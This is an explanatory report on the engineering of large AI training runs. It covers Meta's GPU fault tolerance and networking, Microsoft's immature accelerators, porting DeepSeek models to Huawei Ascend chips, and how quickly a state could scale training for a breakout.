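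Meta no longer restarts the whole run when a GPU fails. It divides the cluster into groups of several thousand GPUs, each with a complete copy of the model. Only the group with the failed GPU stops, and the others go on training. Once repaired, that group copies the current state of the model from the healthy groups while they work on the next batch. At the end of that step, it contributes zeros to the sum of gradients. Every group then applies the same total to the same starting point, so they all end up with identical models, and the healthy groups don't have to wait for the repaired one to catch up.

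This cut the stall after a failure from 10 minutes to 3 in a test on 98,000 GPUs, and Salpekar and colleagues calculate that it raises productive time from 44% to 80%. By the formula for training time, that is equivalent to adding 82,000 GPUs. The gain depends on the estimate that a failure occurs every 18 minutes. If failures came every 50 minutes, the same simple calculation gives a rise from 80% to 94%, equivalent to adding about 17,500 GPUs. The effect on model quality is also somewhat uncertain, because the run trains on less data per step whenever a group is missing. The team found no significant harm to the final model, but it extrapolated this from experiments on 256 GPUs.

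### Keeping the network fast

Network engineers can also raise MFU by speeding up collective communication. *Monitoring Collective Communication Among GPUs* (2021) lists five collective operations in Nvidia's communication library, NCCL. These include AllReduce, which sums the gradients, and AllGather, in which each GPU starts with one piece of the data and ends up with all of it.

GPUs can carry out the same operation in different ways. One is to form a ring in which each GPU passes data to its neighbour. With 1,024 GPUs, a piece of data needs 1,023 steps to reach every GPU. Another is for each GPU to swap data with a partner, then for each pair to swap with another pair, and so on, with the groups doubling in size each round. Every GPU then has all the data after 10 rounds. The ring is slow to reach distant GPUs but puts little strain on the network, since each GPU sends data only to its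 neighbour. Doubling reaches distant GPUs faster but strains the network more.

*Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta made these choices for Llama 4. Its engineers used a ring to sum gradients between distant parts of the cluster, and methods such as doubling for other exchanges. At the time, NCCL offered only the ring for AllGather, so Meta's engineers adapted the alternatives from older supercomputing software.

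A cluster of this size doesn't fit in one building, and messages take longer to travel between GPUs that are farther apart. A message to another rack in the same zone takes 7 times as long as one within a rack, a message to another zone takes 15 times as long, and a message to another building takes 30 times as long. The links between zones and buildings can also carry only about 36% of what the machines could send if they all sent data at once. Engineers therefore put the GPUs that share a layer close together, because those GPUs exchange data constantly, and reserve the long links for copies of the model that only need to combine gradients once per step.

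Long links also need more data in flight. NCCL copied data in small chunks through a buffer on each GPU and paused for confirmation after each chunk, which left long links mostly empty. The copying also took up processor time that the model could have used. Meta's engineers removed the copying and sent each message in one go, but then too much data arrived at the switches at once, queues built up, and performance was disappointing. They fixed this by limiting how much data each GPU could have in flight, with tight limits inside a rack and looser ones between buildings. Together with other changes to the network, this cut the queues in the switches to about a tenth of what they had been for Llama 3.

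In total, Meta's software cut the time Llama 4's training steps took by up to 12% compared with NCCL. A 12% cut would save about 26 days on the hypothetical 214-day run. This is a best case, and NCCL is a general-purpose library that wasn't designed for such a large cluster.

Switches and cables caused only 5.3% of the interruptions in Meta's 32,000-GPU job, so an established team may gain more from a faster network than from one that breaks less often. Network reliability matters more on a new cluster. When Meta was first setting up the larger of its two research clusters, Kokolis and colleagues saw bad links reduce bandwidth by 50% to 75%. The remedy was adaptive routing, in which switches send data around faulty or congested links. This is a standard feature of the equipment, but engineers have to know they need it and check it works.

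### What immature hardware adds

All these results come from Nvidia GPUs, whose faults are fairly well known. *SIGMA* (2025), from Microsoft Research, describes training on what it calls early-life accelerators, chips so new that their software and monitoring tools are still changing. In the first months, a cluster of more than 1,600 of these chips had 5.52 disruptions a day. That is up to 3.5 a day per thousand chips, or seven times the rate for Llama 3, although some of the disruptions may not have stopped a job.

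A job on more than 1,440 chips typically ran for 2.67 hours before it failed. In March 2025, when operators still handled recovery by hand, getting a failed job running again took 2.52 hours on average. At those rates, a job would have been stopped about half the time, even though the cluster was less than a tenth the size of the one that trained Llama 3.

Many of the faults had no error code, and new ones appeared whenever the hardware or software changed. Jobs often failed within 5 to 20 minutes, before training had begun, because a machine was already faulty when the job started. The team therefore tested every machine before letting a job use it. They also cut the time needed to start collecting a new kind of measurement from weeks to minutes, and turned each newly understood fault into a rule that software could apply the next time.

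| Microsoft's early-life cluster | March 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to recover a job | 2.52 hours | 0.16 hours |
| Longest run without a failure, on 1,440 to 2,048 chips | 24 hours | 80 hours |
| Hardware failures resolved without a person | 43% | 98% |
| Share of the cluster available for work | 86% | 98% |

Immature hardware also makes it harder to find the cause of a problem. Some of the vendor's basic routines returned slightly wrong numbers, so when training went badly, the cause could have been the chip, the software or the design of the model. The team took four days to diagnose a bug in one routine and 14 days to diagnose a mistake in how researchers set the model's initial values, which wasted 15 days of training. The team then began comparing each component's output with results from an established platform before training, so researchers could rule out the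 hardware first.

After this, the cluster trained a mixture-of-experts model with 200 billion parameters on 2,048 chips, with only one training-stability problem in 75 days. For breakout, the four months that the improvement took may be the most useful number. Microsoft had experienced staff and was free to ask for help, and its cloud division automated the repair of broken machines for the project. A state that started with equally immature chips and fewer advantages would probably need longer, and four months is already a sixth of a two-year breakout time. But the work is needed only once for each generation of hardware, so it would add little delay if the state's companies had done it before the breakout began.

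### Whether the skill is now a commodity

Much of this knowledge is public. Meta has released the code of its communication software, and Microsoft has released the whole system described in *SIGMA*. Nvidia also builds improvements like these into its products. After Meta shared what it had learned about reducing memory use, the two companies added a similar feature to NCCL, and later versions gained a faster AllGather and a tool for diagnosing hung jobs. A state could use these tools itself or take over a cloud provider that already ran them.

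Simple methods also resolve many failures. In 19 ByteDance jobs on at least 9,600 GPUs, removing a machine that routine checks had flagged resolved 33% of failures, retrying resolved another 23%, and reverting to an earlier version of the code resolved 9%. Only about 1% needed the two-round search for silent corruption.

Meta's research clusters are a good test of standard parts because they used ordinary Nvidia servers and Slurm, a widely used open-source scheduler. Meta had them ready in a year and a half. Kokolis and colleagues estimate that the clusters' largest jobs, on 2,000 to 4,000 GPUs, had about 90% productive time. Reaching 90% on 12,000 GPUs would have required cutting the time to save progress from 5 minutes to about 10 seconds, or cutting the failure rate by more than 80%. ByteDance and others have since published ways to save that quickly.

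On Nvidia hardware, a competent team that follows published practice can probably get most of the benefit on runs of up to perhaps 30,000 chips. Raising productive time to 97% would shorten the 214-day run by 15 days, which wouldn't decide a breakout. But this judgement relies on evidence from companies that employed specialists throughout, and none of these papers reports what happens when people without that experience install the same tools on 10,000 chips.

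The commodity argument is weaker for clusters of 100,000 GPUs. Standard NCCL took more than four minutes to start up on 96,000 GPUs, and in early work on Llama 4 it used about 10 GB of each GPU's 80 GB of memory. Above 64,000 GPUs, some connections failed without an error message because a queue in the operating system had overflowed. Meta had to find and fix these problems itself. Nvidia's diagnostic tool for hung jobs also had trouble distinguishing the original failure from the failures it caused.

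Published code doesn't include everything a new user would need, either. Meta's limits on data in flight suit its own buildings and switches, so engineers elsewhere would have to find their own settings. ByteDance's system has about 40,000 lines of code and depends on the company's internal scheduler. Meta has many specialists but still needed Nvidia's engineers to help track down failures and slow links in its research clusters. Companies that rent from a cloud provider still need such engineers, but the provider employs them. When Microsoft was the provider, its staff had to learn the new hardware along with everyone else.

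Si and colleagues describe a Meta tool that may make it easier to learn these skills without an enormous cluster. It simulates GPUs and their network on ordinary processors, with 32 simulated GPUs on each server. With 3,072 servers, engineers could rehearse starting a job on more than 96,000 GPUs, which is how they discovered the silent connection failures. A state could use the same approach to prepare for a scale it had never reached. It would help with start-up and software bugs, but much less with damaged memory, overheating or a congested link between two buildings.

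## What engineers must rewrite to train on Huawei Ascend

A cluster that never breaks down can still train slowly if its kernels are inefficient. Much of what reliability and network engineers know applies to any large cluster, since cables, disks and servers fail in similar ways whoever made the chips. Kernel engineers need detailed knowledge of one family of chips, so less of what they know transfers from Nvidia to Huawei. Two papers from July 2026 show how much work the move can take. Li, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *SLAI T-Rex*, made the post-training of a very large DeepSeek model almost three times faster on Huawei's Ascend 910C. Yu (2026), in *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference*, had to patch the software twelve times just to run finished models on 16 Ascend cards.

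### How kernel engineers save time

An accelerator can usually calculate faster than its main memory can deliver data. Each chip has a small amount of much faster memory next to its arithmetic units. Engineers who write kernels therefore spend most of their effort on moving less data, or on moving it while the chip calculates something else.

Tiling means cutting a large operation into blocks that fit in the fast memory. Suppose a kernel multiplies two $N \times N$ matrices. If it fetches a full row and a full column from main memory for each of the $N^2$ results, it reads $2N^3$ numbers in total. If it works out the results in blocks of $b \times b$, it can use each number $b$ times after fetching it once, so the total drops to

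$$\frac{2N^3}{b}$$

Multiplying two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices in blocks of 128 by 128 means reading 1.1 billion numbers from slower memory instead of 137 billion. Bigger blocks reduce the reads further, until the fast memory is full. The best block size depends on the chip and the shape of the matrices, so engineers often have to choose it again for a new model. Li and colleagues cut the time of a common matrix multiplication on Ascend by 6.55% just by choosing better block sizes.

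Fusing operations also reduces memory traffic. A program that scales, clips and rounds a large array in three separate kernels reads and writes the whole array three times. A fused kernel reads it once, does all three operations in fast memory and writes the result once.

Engineers also try to keep every part of the chip busy. If a block of data takes 3 microseconds to load, 4 to process and 2 to store, doing these steps in turn takes 9 microseconds per block. A kernel that loads the next block and stores the previous one while it processes the current one needs only 4 microseconds per block, the length of the slowest step. The same approach works between chips, where the program starts a collective communication and, while it waits, calculates something that doesn't depend on the result.

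### Threads in CUDA, pipelines in AscendC

A CUDA programmer writes instructions for one thread, then launches thousands of threads that follow them on different data. The GPU runs these threads in groups of 32. When one group waits for data, the hardware switches to another, so some loading overlaps with calculation without any effort from the programmer.

Ascend leaves more of this to the programmer. Yu describes its cores as combining a matrix unit (which Huawei calls the cube), a vector unit for simpler work such as adding or rounding long rows of numbers, and an engine that moves data. In AscendC, the language for writing Ascend kernels, an engineer decides which data to copy into which part of the fast memory, and when each unit starts and waits. Data passes through several levels of memory on its way to the matrix unit, and each level needs its own block size.

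An AscendC operation also has two parts. The host part runs on the server's ordinary processor, where it sets the block sizes and divides the work among the cores. The device part runs on the accelerator and does the calculation. CUDA programs have host code too, but Li and colleagues see the dependence between the two parts as a particular difficulty of Ascend, because an engineer who changes one part has to keep it consistent with the other.

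The gap is narrower for the fastest Nvidia kernels. Recent Nvidia GPUs also have matrix units and hardware for copying data in the background, and the best CUDA engineers schedule both by hand. But a less experienced programmer can get reasonable speed from CUDA without this manual scheduling, and can copy from many years of public examples, far more than exist for AscendC.

Code structured for a GPU can run correctly on Ascend but slowly. One kernel in the DeepSeek model rescales the values in each row of an array. The team had a version in Triton, a higher-level kernel language that began on GPUs and now has an Ascend version. It gave correct results, but it split the work into 4,096 small blocks, which suits a GPU that switches between thousands of threads. The team rewrote the kernel in AscendC with 48 blocks, so that each core worked through many rows in succession, and it ran 7.5 times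 as fast.

Shan and Patel found a related effect on the newer Ascend 950PR. They ran a small memory test on a version of the chip that appears to have 56 vector cores. The measured delay was 182 nanoseconds with 56 blocks and 391 with 64, probably because the last eight blocks had to wait for a second round. The 950PR comes in several versions with different core counts and memory sizes, so the best settings for one may not suit another.

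### From PyTorch down to the chip

Most researchers write their models in PyTorch, an open-source library that works on many kinds of chips. On Ascend, an adapter called torch_npu passes each PyTorch operation to a matching kernel in CANN. The table compares the layers on the two platforms.

| Layer | Nvidia | Ascend | What carries over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model code | PyTorch | PyTorch with torch_npu | Most of the code |
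| Training framework | Megatron-LM | MindSpeed-LLM | The ways of dividing a model, but often not the best settings |
| Ready-made operations | CUDA libraries | CANN's operator library | The PyTorch commands, where CANN has a matching kernel |
| Automatic optimisation | TorchInductor and CUDA Graph | ACL Graph | The general idea |
| Custom kernels | CUDA and Triton | AscendC and Triton-Ascend | The mathematics; Triton code may run, but slowly |
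| Communication | NCCL | HCCL | The collective operations, but not the tuning |

A researcher who only writes PyTorch may notice little difference until a model uses an operation that CANN lacks or handles slowly. On Nvidia chips, TorchInductor can often generate a fused kernel automatically. Yu reports that the Ascend software for serving models has no equivalent, so any operation outside the ready-made library runs separately and more slowly.

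HCCL, Huawei's communication library, does the same job as Nvidia's NCCL, so an engineer who understands AllReduce on one platform understands it on the other. But the published work on very large clusters is mostly based on NCCL. To use Meta's fixes for long links and slow start-up on Ascend, for example, engineers would have to write new code and take new measurements.

### Where a training step on the 910C spent its time

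Li and colleagues at the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute wanted to post-train all 1.6 trillion parameters of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a mixture-of-experts model, on a CloudMatrix384, Huawei's supernode of Ascend 910C chips. The open-source recipe they started from reached an MFU of 11.67%. They raised it to 34.22%, slightly above the 30% assumed for the hypothetical 214-day run. By the formula for training time, a run that takes six months at 34.22% would take almost a year and a half at 11.67%.

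They began by timing every operation in one training step. Communication made up 52.2% of the time the chips spent running kernels.

| Reason for the communication | Share of communication time | Share of all kernel time |
|---|---|---|
| Adding partial results within a layer, and combining gradients | 48.4% | 25.2% |
| Passing data from one group of layers to the next | 36.7% | 19.2% |
| Sending tokens to their experts and back | 14.5% | 7.6% |
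| Other | 0.4% | 0.2% |

The second row comes from pipeline parallelism, which puts successive layers on different chips. The chips spent much of that time waiting, because each one can't begin until the one before it has finished, and some had more work than others. Sending tokens to experts often takes up much of the training time of a mixture-of-experts model, but it was fairly quick here because the supernode has fast links between its chips.

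The next table covers calculation alone and lists five of the costliest operations.

| Operation | Times per step | Average duration | Share of calculation time | Time its arithmetic unit was active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse attention, backward pass | 224 | 27.6 ms | 16.9% | 9.5% |
| Ordinary matrix multiplication | 5,600 | 0.84 ms | 12.8% | 52.5% |
| Matrix multiplication in the experts | 1,344 | 2.59 ms | 9.5% | 86.8% |
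| Converting between number formats | 40,063 | 0.055 ms | 6.0% | 5.7% |
| Addition | 16,579 | 0.119 ms | 5.4% | 14.0% |

Attention is the part of a model that relates each token to earlier ones. DeepSeek-V4 uses sparse attention, which relates each token to only a small selection of them. Its backward pass, which calculates gradients for training, took longer than any other operation. The kernel did little arithmetic and spent most of its time locating and fetching scattered pieces of data.

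The step also ran 206,503 small operations, called kernels. Of these, 58% finished in under 20 microseconds and together took up only 2.2% of the calculation time, excluding the overhead of starting each one. Slightly longer kernels took up more of the time. Converting numbers from one format to another took 6%, and much of that conversion was unnecessary.

### Fewer exchanges and more free memory

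Several of these problems came from a shortage of memory, since each 910C has only 64 GB. For each parameter, the optimiser, the part of the program that updates the model, stores a high-precision copy and two running averages, at 4 bytes each. For 1.6 trillion parameters, that comes to 19 TB, enough to fill 300 chips and leave no room for anything else.

Li and colleagues moved this data to the servers' ordinary memory. A simple version is slow because the chip waits while the data travels in both directions. The team divided the data into pieces so that a chip could update one piece while the next arrived and the previous one left. The freed chip memory can hold more training data at once, or intermediate results that the chips would otherwise have to recalculate.

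The team split the attention layers between two chips and left each expert whole. A simple setup would have had to split each layer among four chips to make the model fit. Splitting less reduced the exchanges between chips within a layer and gave the matrix units larger blocks, which they process more efficiently.

The team chose a pipeline schedule that gives each chip several smaller groups of layers, so that it waits less for the others. They decided against DualPipeV, a schedule based on DeepSeek's own work. DualPipeV saves time by running the exchanges between experts during other calculations, but on this machine those exchanges were only 14.5% of the communication time. It also needs room for two parts of the model on each chip, and memory use already peaked at 52 to 55 GB. A schedule that makes sense on one cluster can therefore be a poor choice on another, even for the same family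 of models.

They also used the chips' idle time inside each mixture-of-experts layer. The model routes each token to some of its experts, and the chips can't exchange tokens until they have the counts of how many will go where. Every token also goes through one shared expert regardless of the routing, so the team moved that expert's calculation earlier, into that idle time.

### Rewriting the kernels

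The sparse-attention kernel was slow partly because it fetched pieces of earlier text separately for every token, even though neighbouring tokens select almost the same pieces. An AI agent called AuraKernel tuned the kernel to handle several neighbouring tokens together. It also switched the largest intermediate results passed between the matrix and vector units to a 16-bit format, because those results travel through main memory. The backward pass became 1.21 to 1.24 times as fast, and the forward pass 1.09 to 1.23 times as fast.

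For the small operations, the team instead identified groups that together did one job and wrote a fused kernel for each group. The table gives the total time per training step. Hyper-connections carry several parallel streams of data between layers, and DeepSeek-V4 uses DeepSeek's own variant.

| Job | Operations per step | Time per step | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyper-connections before a layer, forward | 14,336 → 8,064 | 1.29 s → 0.43 s | 3.03 |
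| Hyper-connections before a layer, backward | 21,504 → 17,920 | 1.91 s → 1.02 s | 1.88 |
| Hyper-connections after a layer, forward | 7,168 → 3,584 | 1.71 s → 0.62 s | 2.74 |
| Activation function, forward | 5,376 → 896 | 1.48 s → 0.17 s | 8.86 |
| Activation function, backward | 5,824 → 448 | 0.81 s → 0.25 s | 3.27 |
| Position encoding, forward | 14,208 → 2,176 | 1.42 s → 0.61 s | 2.33 |
| Position encoding, backward | 15,744 → 2,176 | 1.60 s → 0.45 s | 3.54 |

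The activation function is a short formula that the model applies to the data inside each expert. DeepSeek-V4 also limits the values to a fixed range. This takes only a few lines of PyTorch, but PyTorch turned them into 13 operations in the backward pass, including comparisons, format conversions and a step that joined two arrays. The team worked out the formula for the gradient, wrote it as one kernel and checked the results against PyTorch's.

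The original code for position encoding, which marks each token's place in the text, rotates pairs of values by treating them as complex numbers. The 910C has no built-in type for complex numbers, so the new kernel does the same rotation with real numbers. The program also prepared the same tables of sines and cosines at every step, so the team changed it to store them after the first step and reuse them.

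Part of the gain in the hyper-connections came from moving one conversion. The Python code had changed 16-bit data into 32-bit data early in that stage, which doubled the amount of data every later operation had to move. Keeping the data in 16 bits and converting it only inside the vector unit saved more than half a second per step.

The seven fusions save 6.7 seconds per step and the faster attention kernels save another one or two, together about a tenth of the roughly 80 seconds of kernel time in the profile. Tripling the speed requires cutting step time by two-thirds, so most of the gain probably came from dividing the model differently, managing memory and hiding communication, unless the fusions also removed a lot of idle time between kernels. That work requires a good understanding of the supernode and the model, but much less knowledge of AscendC.

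### How hard the 910C really was

The rise in MFU from 11.67% to 34.22% overstates how difficult Ascend is, because it also depends on how poor the starting point was. Needless format conversions would slow down an Nvidia GPU too. ByteDance's engineers, also starting from plain code, raised MFU by a factor of 1.58 in a mixture-of-experts model on Nvidia chips. Li and colleagues raised it by a factor of 2.93 on Ascend. This suggests that an untuned recipe loses more efficiency on Ascend, but the comparison doesn't show how much more, because Li and colleagues trained a different and more complicated model.

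Cluster size also matters, but the paper doesn't give it for V4-Pro. It describes a run of the smaller DeepSeek-V4-Flash on eight servers with 128 chips in total. The run completed all 800 steps without skipping any or producing invalid numbers. Each step used up to about a million tokens, so the run used at most 840 million, while pre-training a frontier model takes trillions. At the failure rate of Llama 3's GPUs, 128 chips would run for more than two weeks between interruptions. A clean run of this size is therefore good evidence that the software works, but weak evidence about reliability on thousands of chips.

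The paper lists 65 people: 24 core contributors, 37 other contributors and four project leaders. Much of their work was teaching the model to solve planning and scheduling problems, which had nothing to do with chips. The systems team must therefore have been smaller than 65, but the list doesn't separate the two groups. DeepSeek released a preview of V4 in April 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek and Huawei release open-source Ascend AI programming tools*, so the team got these results in about three months unless it had earlier access.

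This result is fairly encouraging for a state planning a breakout. A few dozen people, some presumably with Ascend experience, could make a very inefficient setup usable within a few months. But training with tens of thousands of chips would bring problems that never appear with 128.

### Twelve patches to run finished models

Even running a finished model, which needs no gradients, optimiser or checkpoints, can take a lot of work on Ascend. Yu, of the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, ran two jobs on one server with 16 Ascend 910 cards. In the first, a compressed DeepSeek-V4-Flash graded answers from twenty other AI models. In the second, a version of the model that could also process images answered questions from standard tests. Both jobs used vLLM-Ascend, the Ascend version of a popular open-source program for serving models.

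Neither job worked at first. Yu made twelve patches to vLLM-Ascend, mostly in the code that defines the model and the code that runs it. Several bugs appeared only when the model was split into successive groups of layers. The standard setup for text doesn't split the model this way, but the image model was too large for that setup. In one case, the software started normally but crashed at the first real request because it had never reserved memory for part of the attention calculation.

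The most troubling bug made the model produce wrong answers without crashing. DeepSeek's parallel streams should stay separate as data moves through the layers, but the software merged them into one whenever the data moved to the next group of chips, then made identical copies. Yu recommends comparing intermediate results with those from a trusted platform, much as Microsoft's team did with its early-life accelerators.

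Yu also had to turn off features that would have made the models faster. Two methods of sharing work among the chips failed with images. The image model ran without graph capture, which records a sequence of kernels so that the chip can replay it with less delay. The most reliable setup for the grading model also left out speculative decoding, in which a fast predictor proposes tokens for the main model to check.

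Under heavy use, the chips still sometimes stopped with an out-of-range memory address error. The error came from inside CANN's compiled kernels and gave only a numeric code and technical details of the chip's state, so Yu could not trace its cause. A separate program checked the service every 30 seconds and restarted it after a failure. The grading service also worked best with only about four streams of requests at once. With six, the queue grew, and each stream ran at about a fifth of its earlier speed.

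Both jobs eventually worked, and the image model's test scores matched or exceeded those from the original software. Yu concludes that the hardware is capable and engineering effort costs more than the equipment. That conclusion comes from one person's experience with one server and one version of the software, and Yu chose two unusually difficult jobs. Many of the twelve bugs were in vLLM-Ascend, which a training team wouldn't use. The faults inside CANN are more relevant to training. An error that restarts one service would stop a whole training job. However, Yu doesn't say how often it occurred, and the 800-step run on 128 chips finished normally.

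### What newer tools spare an engineer

Huawei has tried to make this work easier. In 2025, it promised to open most of CANN's source code. It also designed the Ascend 950 series so that engineers can program the vector unit with many threads, as in CUDA, as well as with the older method. Engineers can use the source to adapt an existing kernel or look for the cause of a fault, but only if they understand the code. Yu could not trace the CANN faults in mid-2026, after Huawei's deadline for opening the source. Programming with threads should help most with irregular work, such as fetching scattered data for sparse attention. It doesn't help engineers who use the 910C, and the matrix unit still needs careful scheduling of its own.

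DeepSeek's tools from September 2026 save more work because they include finished kernels. Tom's Hardware reports that DeepSeek developed them with Huawei's support and tested two libraries, DeepGEMM-Ascend and DeepEP-Ascend, on the Ascend 950. DeepGEMM-Ascend does matrix multiplication and other calculations in 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit formats. It uses the same commands as DeepSeek's library for Nvidia chips, so programs that already call that library need few changes. DeepEP-Ascend sends tokens to their experts and collects the results, during both training and inference. TileLang, the higher-level kernel language that Liang praised to investors, can now generate code for the 950 directly and handle much of the scheduling and synchronisation automatically.

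In December, DeepSeek also released DeepInfer, the software it uses to serve V4.1 Flash to customers on the Ascend 950. It includes kernels, communication, memory management and scheduling. In TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026), DeepSeek says the system already handles substantial live traffic. Over two hours, it produced about 138 tokens per second for each stream, with a typical wait of 0.28 seconds for the first token. These are DeepSeek's own figures, and most of the input had already been processed and stored. Even so, the system performed far better than Yu's service, which struggled with six streams on older cards a few months before.

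| Tool | What it spares an engineer | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| DeepGEMM-Ascend | Writing and tuning matrix multiplications | Most of the small operations around them |
| DeepEP-Ascend | Writing the exchange of tokens between experts | Combining gradients, and communication within and between layers |
| TileLang for the 950 | Much of the detailed scheduling in a new kernel | Deciding what to fuse, and checking correctness and speed |
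| DeepInfer | Building a system to serve models | Gradients, the optimiser and checkpoints |

The 910C profile gives an idea of how much this would help with training. Matrix multiplication already used the chip better than any other major operation, so a better library would gain little there. Exchanging data between experts took only 7.6% of kernel time. Combining results across chips, waiting in the pipeline and the backward pass of sparse attention took the most time. Shan and Patel list FlashMLA, DeepSeek's attention library, among the September releases, but it began as a library for running finished models, and that requires no backward pass. The profile could be quite different on the 950, because faster calculation would make communication a larger share of each step.

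It is also unclear how fast TileLang runs on Ascend. Liang's claim that it loses only 1% to 2% was about replacing Nvidia's kernels. In the SLAI project, rewriting four Triton kernels in AscendC made them 1.9 to 7.6 times as fast. TileLang may do much better than Triton because it gives engineers more control over blocks and fast memory, but someone who knows the chip will have to check, at least for the operations that take up most of a training step.

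The tools also cover a limited scale. DeepSeek and Huawei tuned calculation and communication together on a supernode of 128 chips. The 200,000 Ascend 950s in Liang's estimate would fill more than 1,500 such supernodes, and engineers would also have to make the links between supernodes work efficiently.

Published kernels help most when a new model resembles an old one. Li and colleagues also plan to release theirs, so the next team to train a model like DeepSeek-V4 on the 910C could start with much of the work done. Li and colleagues had to write so many kernels because V4's sparse attention and its variant of hyper-connections were new. A state in a hurry could save months by scaling up a published design. If its researchers wanted a new kind of attention, its engineers would have to write new kernels for that part, and thousands of chips could run inefficiently until a small team finished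 them.

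## How far training on Ascend has come and how long it took

Huawei introduced CANN in 2019, twelve years after CUDA, and for years few companies trained models with it. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) found that over 90% of 130 notable Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024 were trained on Western hardware. The first one reportedly trained entirely on Chinese hardware was iFlytek's Spark 3.5, in January 2024.

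### Huawei's engineers at other companies

In September 2024, the Financial Times reported complaints about Huawei's AI chips as Chinese companies tried to switch to them. The Asia Business Daily's *"Complaints Mount" Huawei AI Chip... Can It Become an 'NVIDIA Alternative'?* repeats several of these. An engineer whom Baidu had briefed on Huawei's processors said they crashed often, which complicated development. A researcher inside Huawei said CANN made Ascend products difficult and unstable to use and got in the way of testing. OODA Loop's *Huawei’s bug-ridden software hampers China’s efforts to replace Nvidia in AI* includes another complaint, that poor documentation made random errors hard to trace and it took a talented developer to read the source code and find the cause.

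Huawei sent engineers to Baidu, iFlytek and Tencent to help them move training code from CUDA to CANN. It also opened a website where developers could suggest improvements to the software. A former Baidu employee attributed the visits to good customer service, but they were probably also necessary. When documentation is poor, the people who wrote the software know things that nobody else can look up. Even iFlytek, which announced a model trained on Chinese hardware, needed a visit, though the help may have come before that model.

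### Huawei's own models

The best early results came from Huawei itself. In *Pangu Ultra* (April 2025), its Pangu Team describes training a 135-billion-parameter model on 8,192 Ascend chips. The run covered 13.2 trillion tokens and reached an MFU of over 50%, compared with the 34% that Li and colleagues later got from DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Pangu Ultra is a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token. This makes each chip's work predictable and avoids exchanging tokens between experts.

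Keeping so many chips busy was the main difficulty. The engineers cut the idle time from waiting in the pipeline from 30.45% to 6.8% by using the kind of schedule that Li and colleagues later used and by balancing the work more carefully. They also used a fused attention kernel made for Ascend. The researchers stopped the loss from jumping by changing the model's initial parameter values and how it rescales data inside each layer.

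A standard approximation gives the size of the run:

$$\text{required FLOP} \approx 6 \times \text{active parameters} \times \text{training tokens}$$

For each token, training takes about one multiplication and one addition per active parameter to make a prediction, then about twice as much work to calculate gradients. By this estimate, training Pangu Ultra took 1.07 × 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times the ceiling in the MIRI draft. Blablová and Rahman list the Ascend 910B's peak speed as 376 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. If the chips were 910Bs, the run would have taken about 80 days without interruptions.

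A month later, in *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025), the Pangu Team reported training a mixture-of-experts model with 718 billion parameters on about 6,000 chips. MFU was lower, at 30.0%, but up from the 18.9% the team had reached on about 4,000 chips, and each chip processed 1.6 times as many tokens per second. The engineers changed how tokens are sent to experts so that the slow links between servers and the fast links inside them carry different parts of the exchange. They also moved some intermediate results to the servers' ordinary memory and shifted experts between chips when some chips were overloaded.

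Part of the improvement may have come from choosing a model that suited the chip. Before training, Huawei's team simulated how fast about 10,000 possible designs would run on the 910B. The simulator predicted 3.03 seconds for a test on 128 chips that took 3.40, and 15.49 seconds for a step of the full run that took 17.20. The team chose a design with 61 layers. In the simulation, a version with 66 trained almost 15% more slowly, partly because it required more computation. Ascend has a lot of computing power relative to its memory bandwidth, so the team preferred wide layers, which do more arithmetic for each piece of data they fetch.

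The figures for both runs come from Huawei, which has an interest in good results because it sells the chips. But if they are roughly right, by spring 2025 its own engineers could train a large model on several thousand Ascends about as efficiently as many teams do on Nvidia GPUs.

### DeepSeek's failed run

DeepSeek could not do the same. After it released its R1 model in January 2025, Chinese authorities encouraged it to move from Nvidia to Ascend, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues*, which summarises a Financial Times report from August 2025. DeepSeek ran into persistent technical problems when it tried to train R1's successor, R2.

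Two people told the Financial Times that Huawei had sent a team of engineers to DeepSeek's office, but that DeepSeek still couldn't complete a successful training run on Ascend. The newspaper's *Upcoming DeepSeek AI model failed to train using Huawei’s chips* also says that people in the industry complain of poor stability, slow links between chips and software inferior to Nvidia's. Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek reportedly urged by Chinese authorities to train new model* reports that DeepSeek went back to Nvidia for training and kept Ascend for running the finished model.

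DeepSeek failed to train a model on Ascend a few months after Huawei had published papers about doing so. Huawei's team had chosen a model to fit the chip and could ask CANN's developers to change the software. DeepSeek had its own design and habits, such as training in FP8, an 8-bit floating-point format that the Ascend 910C doesn't support natively. Either of these differences could explain the failure, as could a larger cluster or a fault that Huawei had never encountered.

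DeepSeek could also return to Nvidia chips and was losing time to competitors, so it had little reason to spend another six months on the problem. A state without that option would presumably have continued. Still, this is the clearest case in which engineering problems held back a project that already had chips, and in which sending more experts didn't solve them in time.

### What Ascend did for DeepSeek-V4

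By April 2026, DeepSeek was using Ascend for at least part of its work. According to *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026), an analysis in the newsletter Tech Buzz China, Reuters reported that DeepSeek-V4 was partly trained on Ascend chips. Huawei's statement didn't specify the stage at which the chips were used.

Some stages of training are much easier to move to a new chip than others. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers to a problem, another program scores them, and the model learns from the better ones. Most of the time goes to producing answers, which is the same work as serving customers. Separate copies of the model can do this, so a failure in one copy doesn't stop the others. But pre-training requires every chip to exchange gradients at every step. Cunningham calculates that DeepSeek's 16,000 Ascends could have handled its customers'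 requests and much of its post-training, but sees no proof that they did any pre-training.

*DeepSeek made its upcoming 4.0 model available for performance testing*, a news item from DeepLearning.AI, reports that before the release an unnamed senior Trump administration official said DeepSeek had trained V4 in China on Nvidia's most advanced chips. It also reports, citing Reuters, that DeepSeek gave Huawei several weeks with an early version of the model to prepare its software. The official's claim and Huawei's could both be true if DeepSeek used Nvidia chips for pre-training and Ascend chips for some of the rest.

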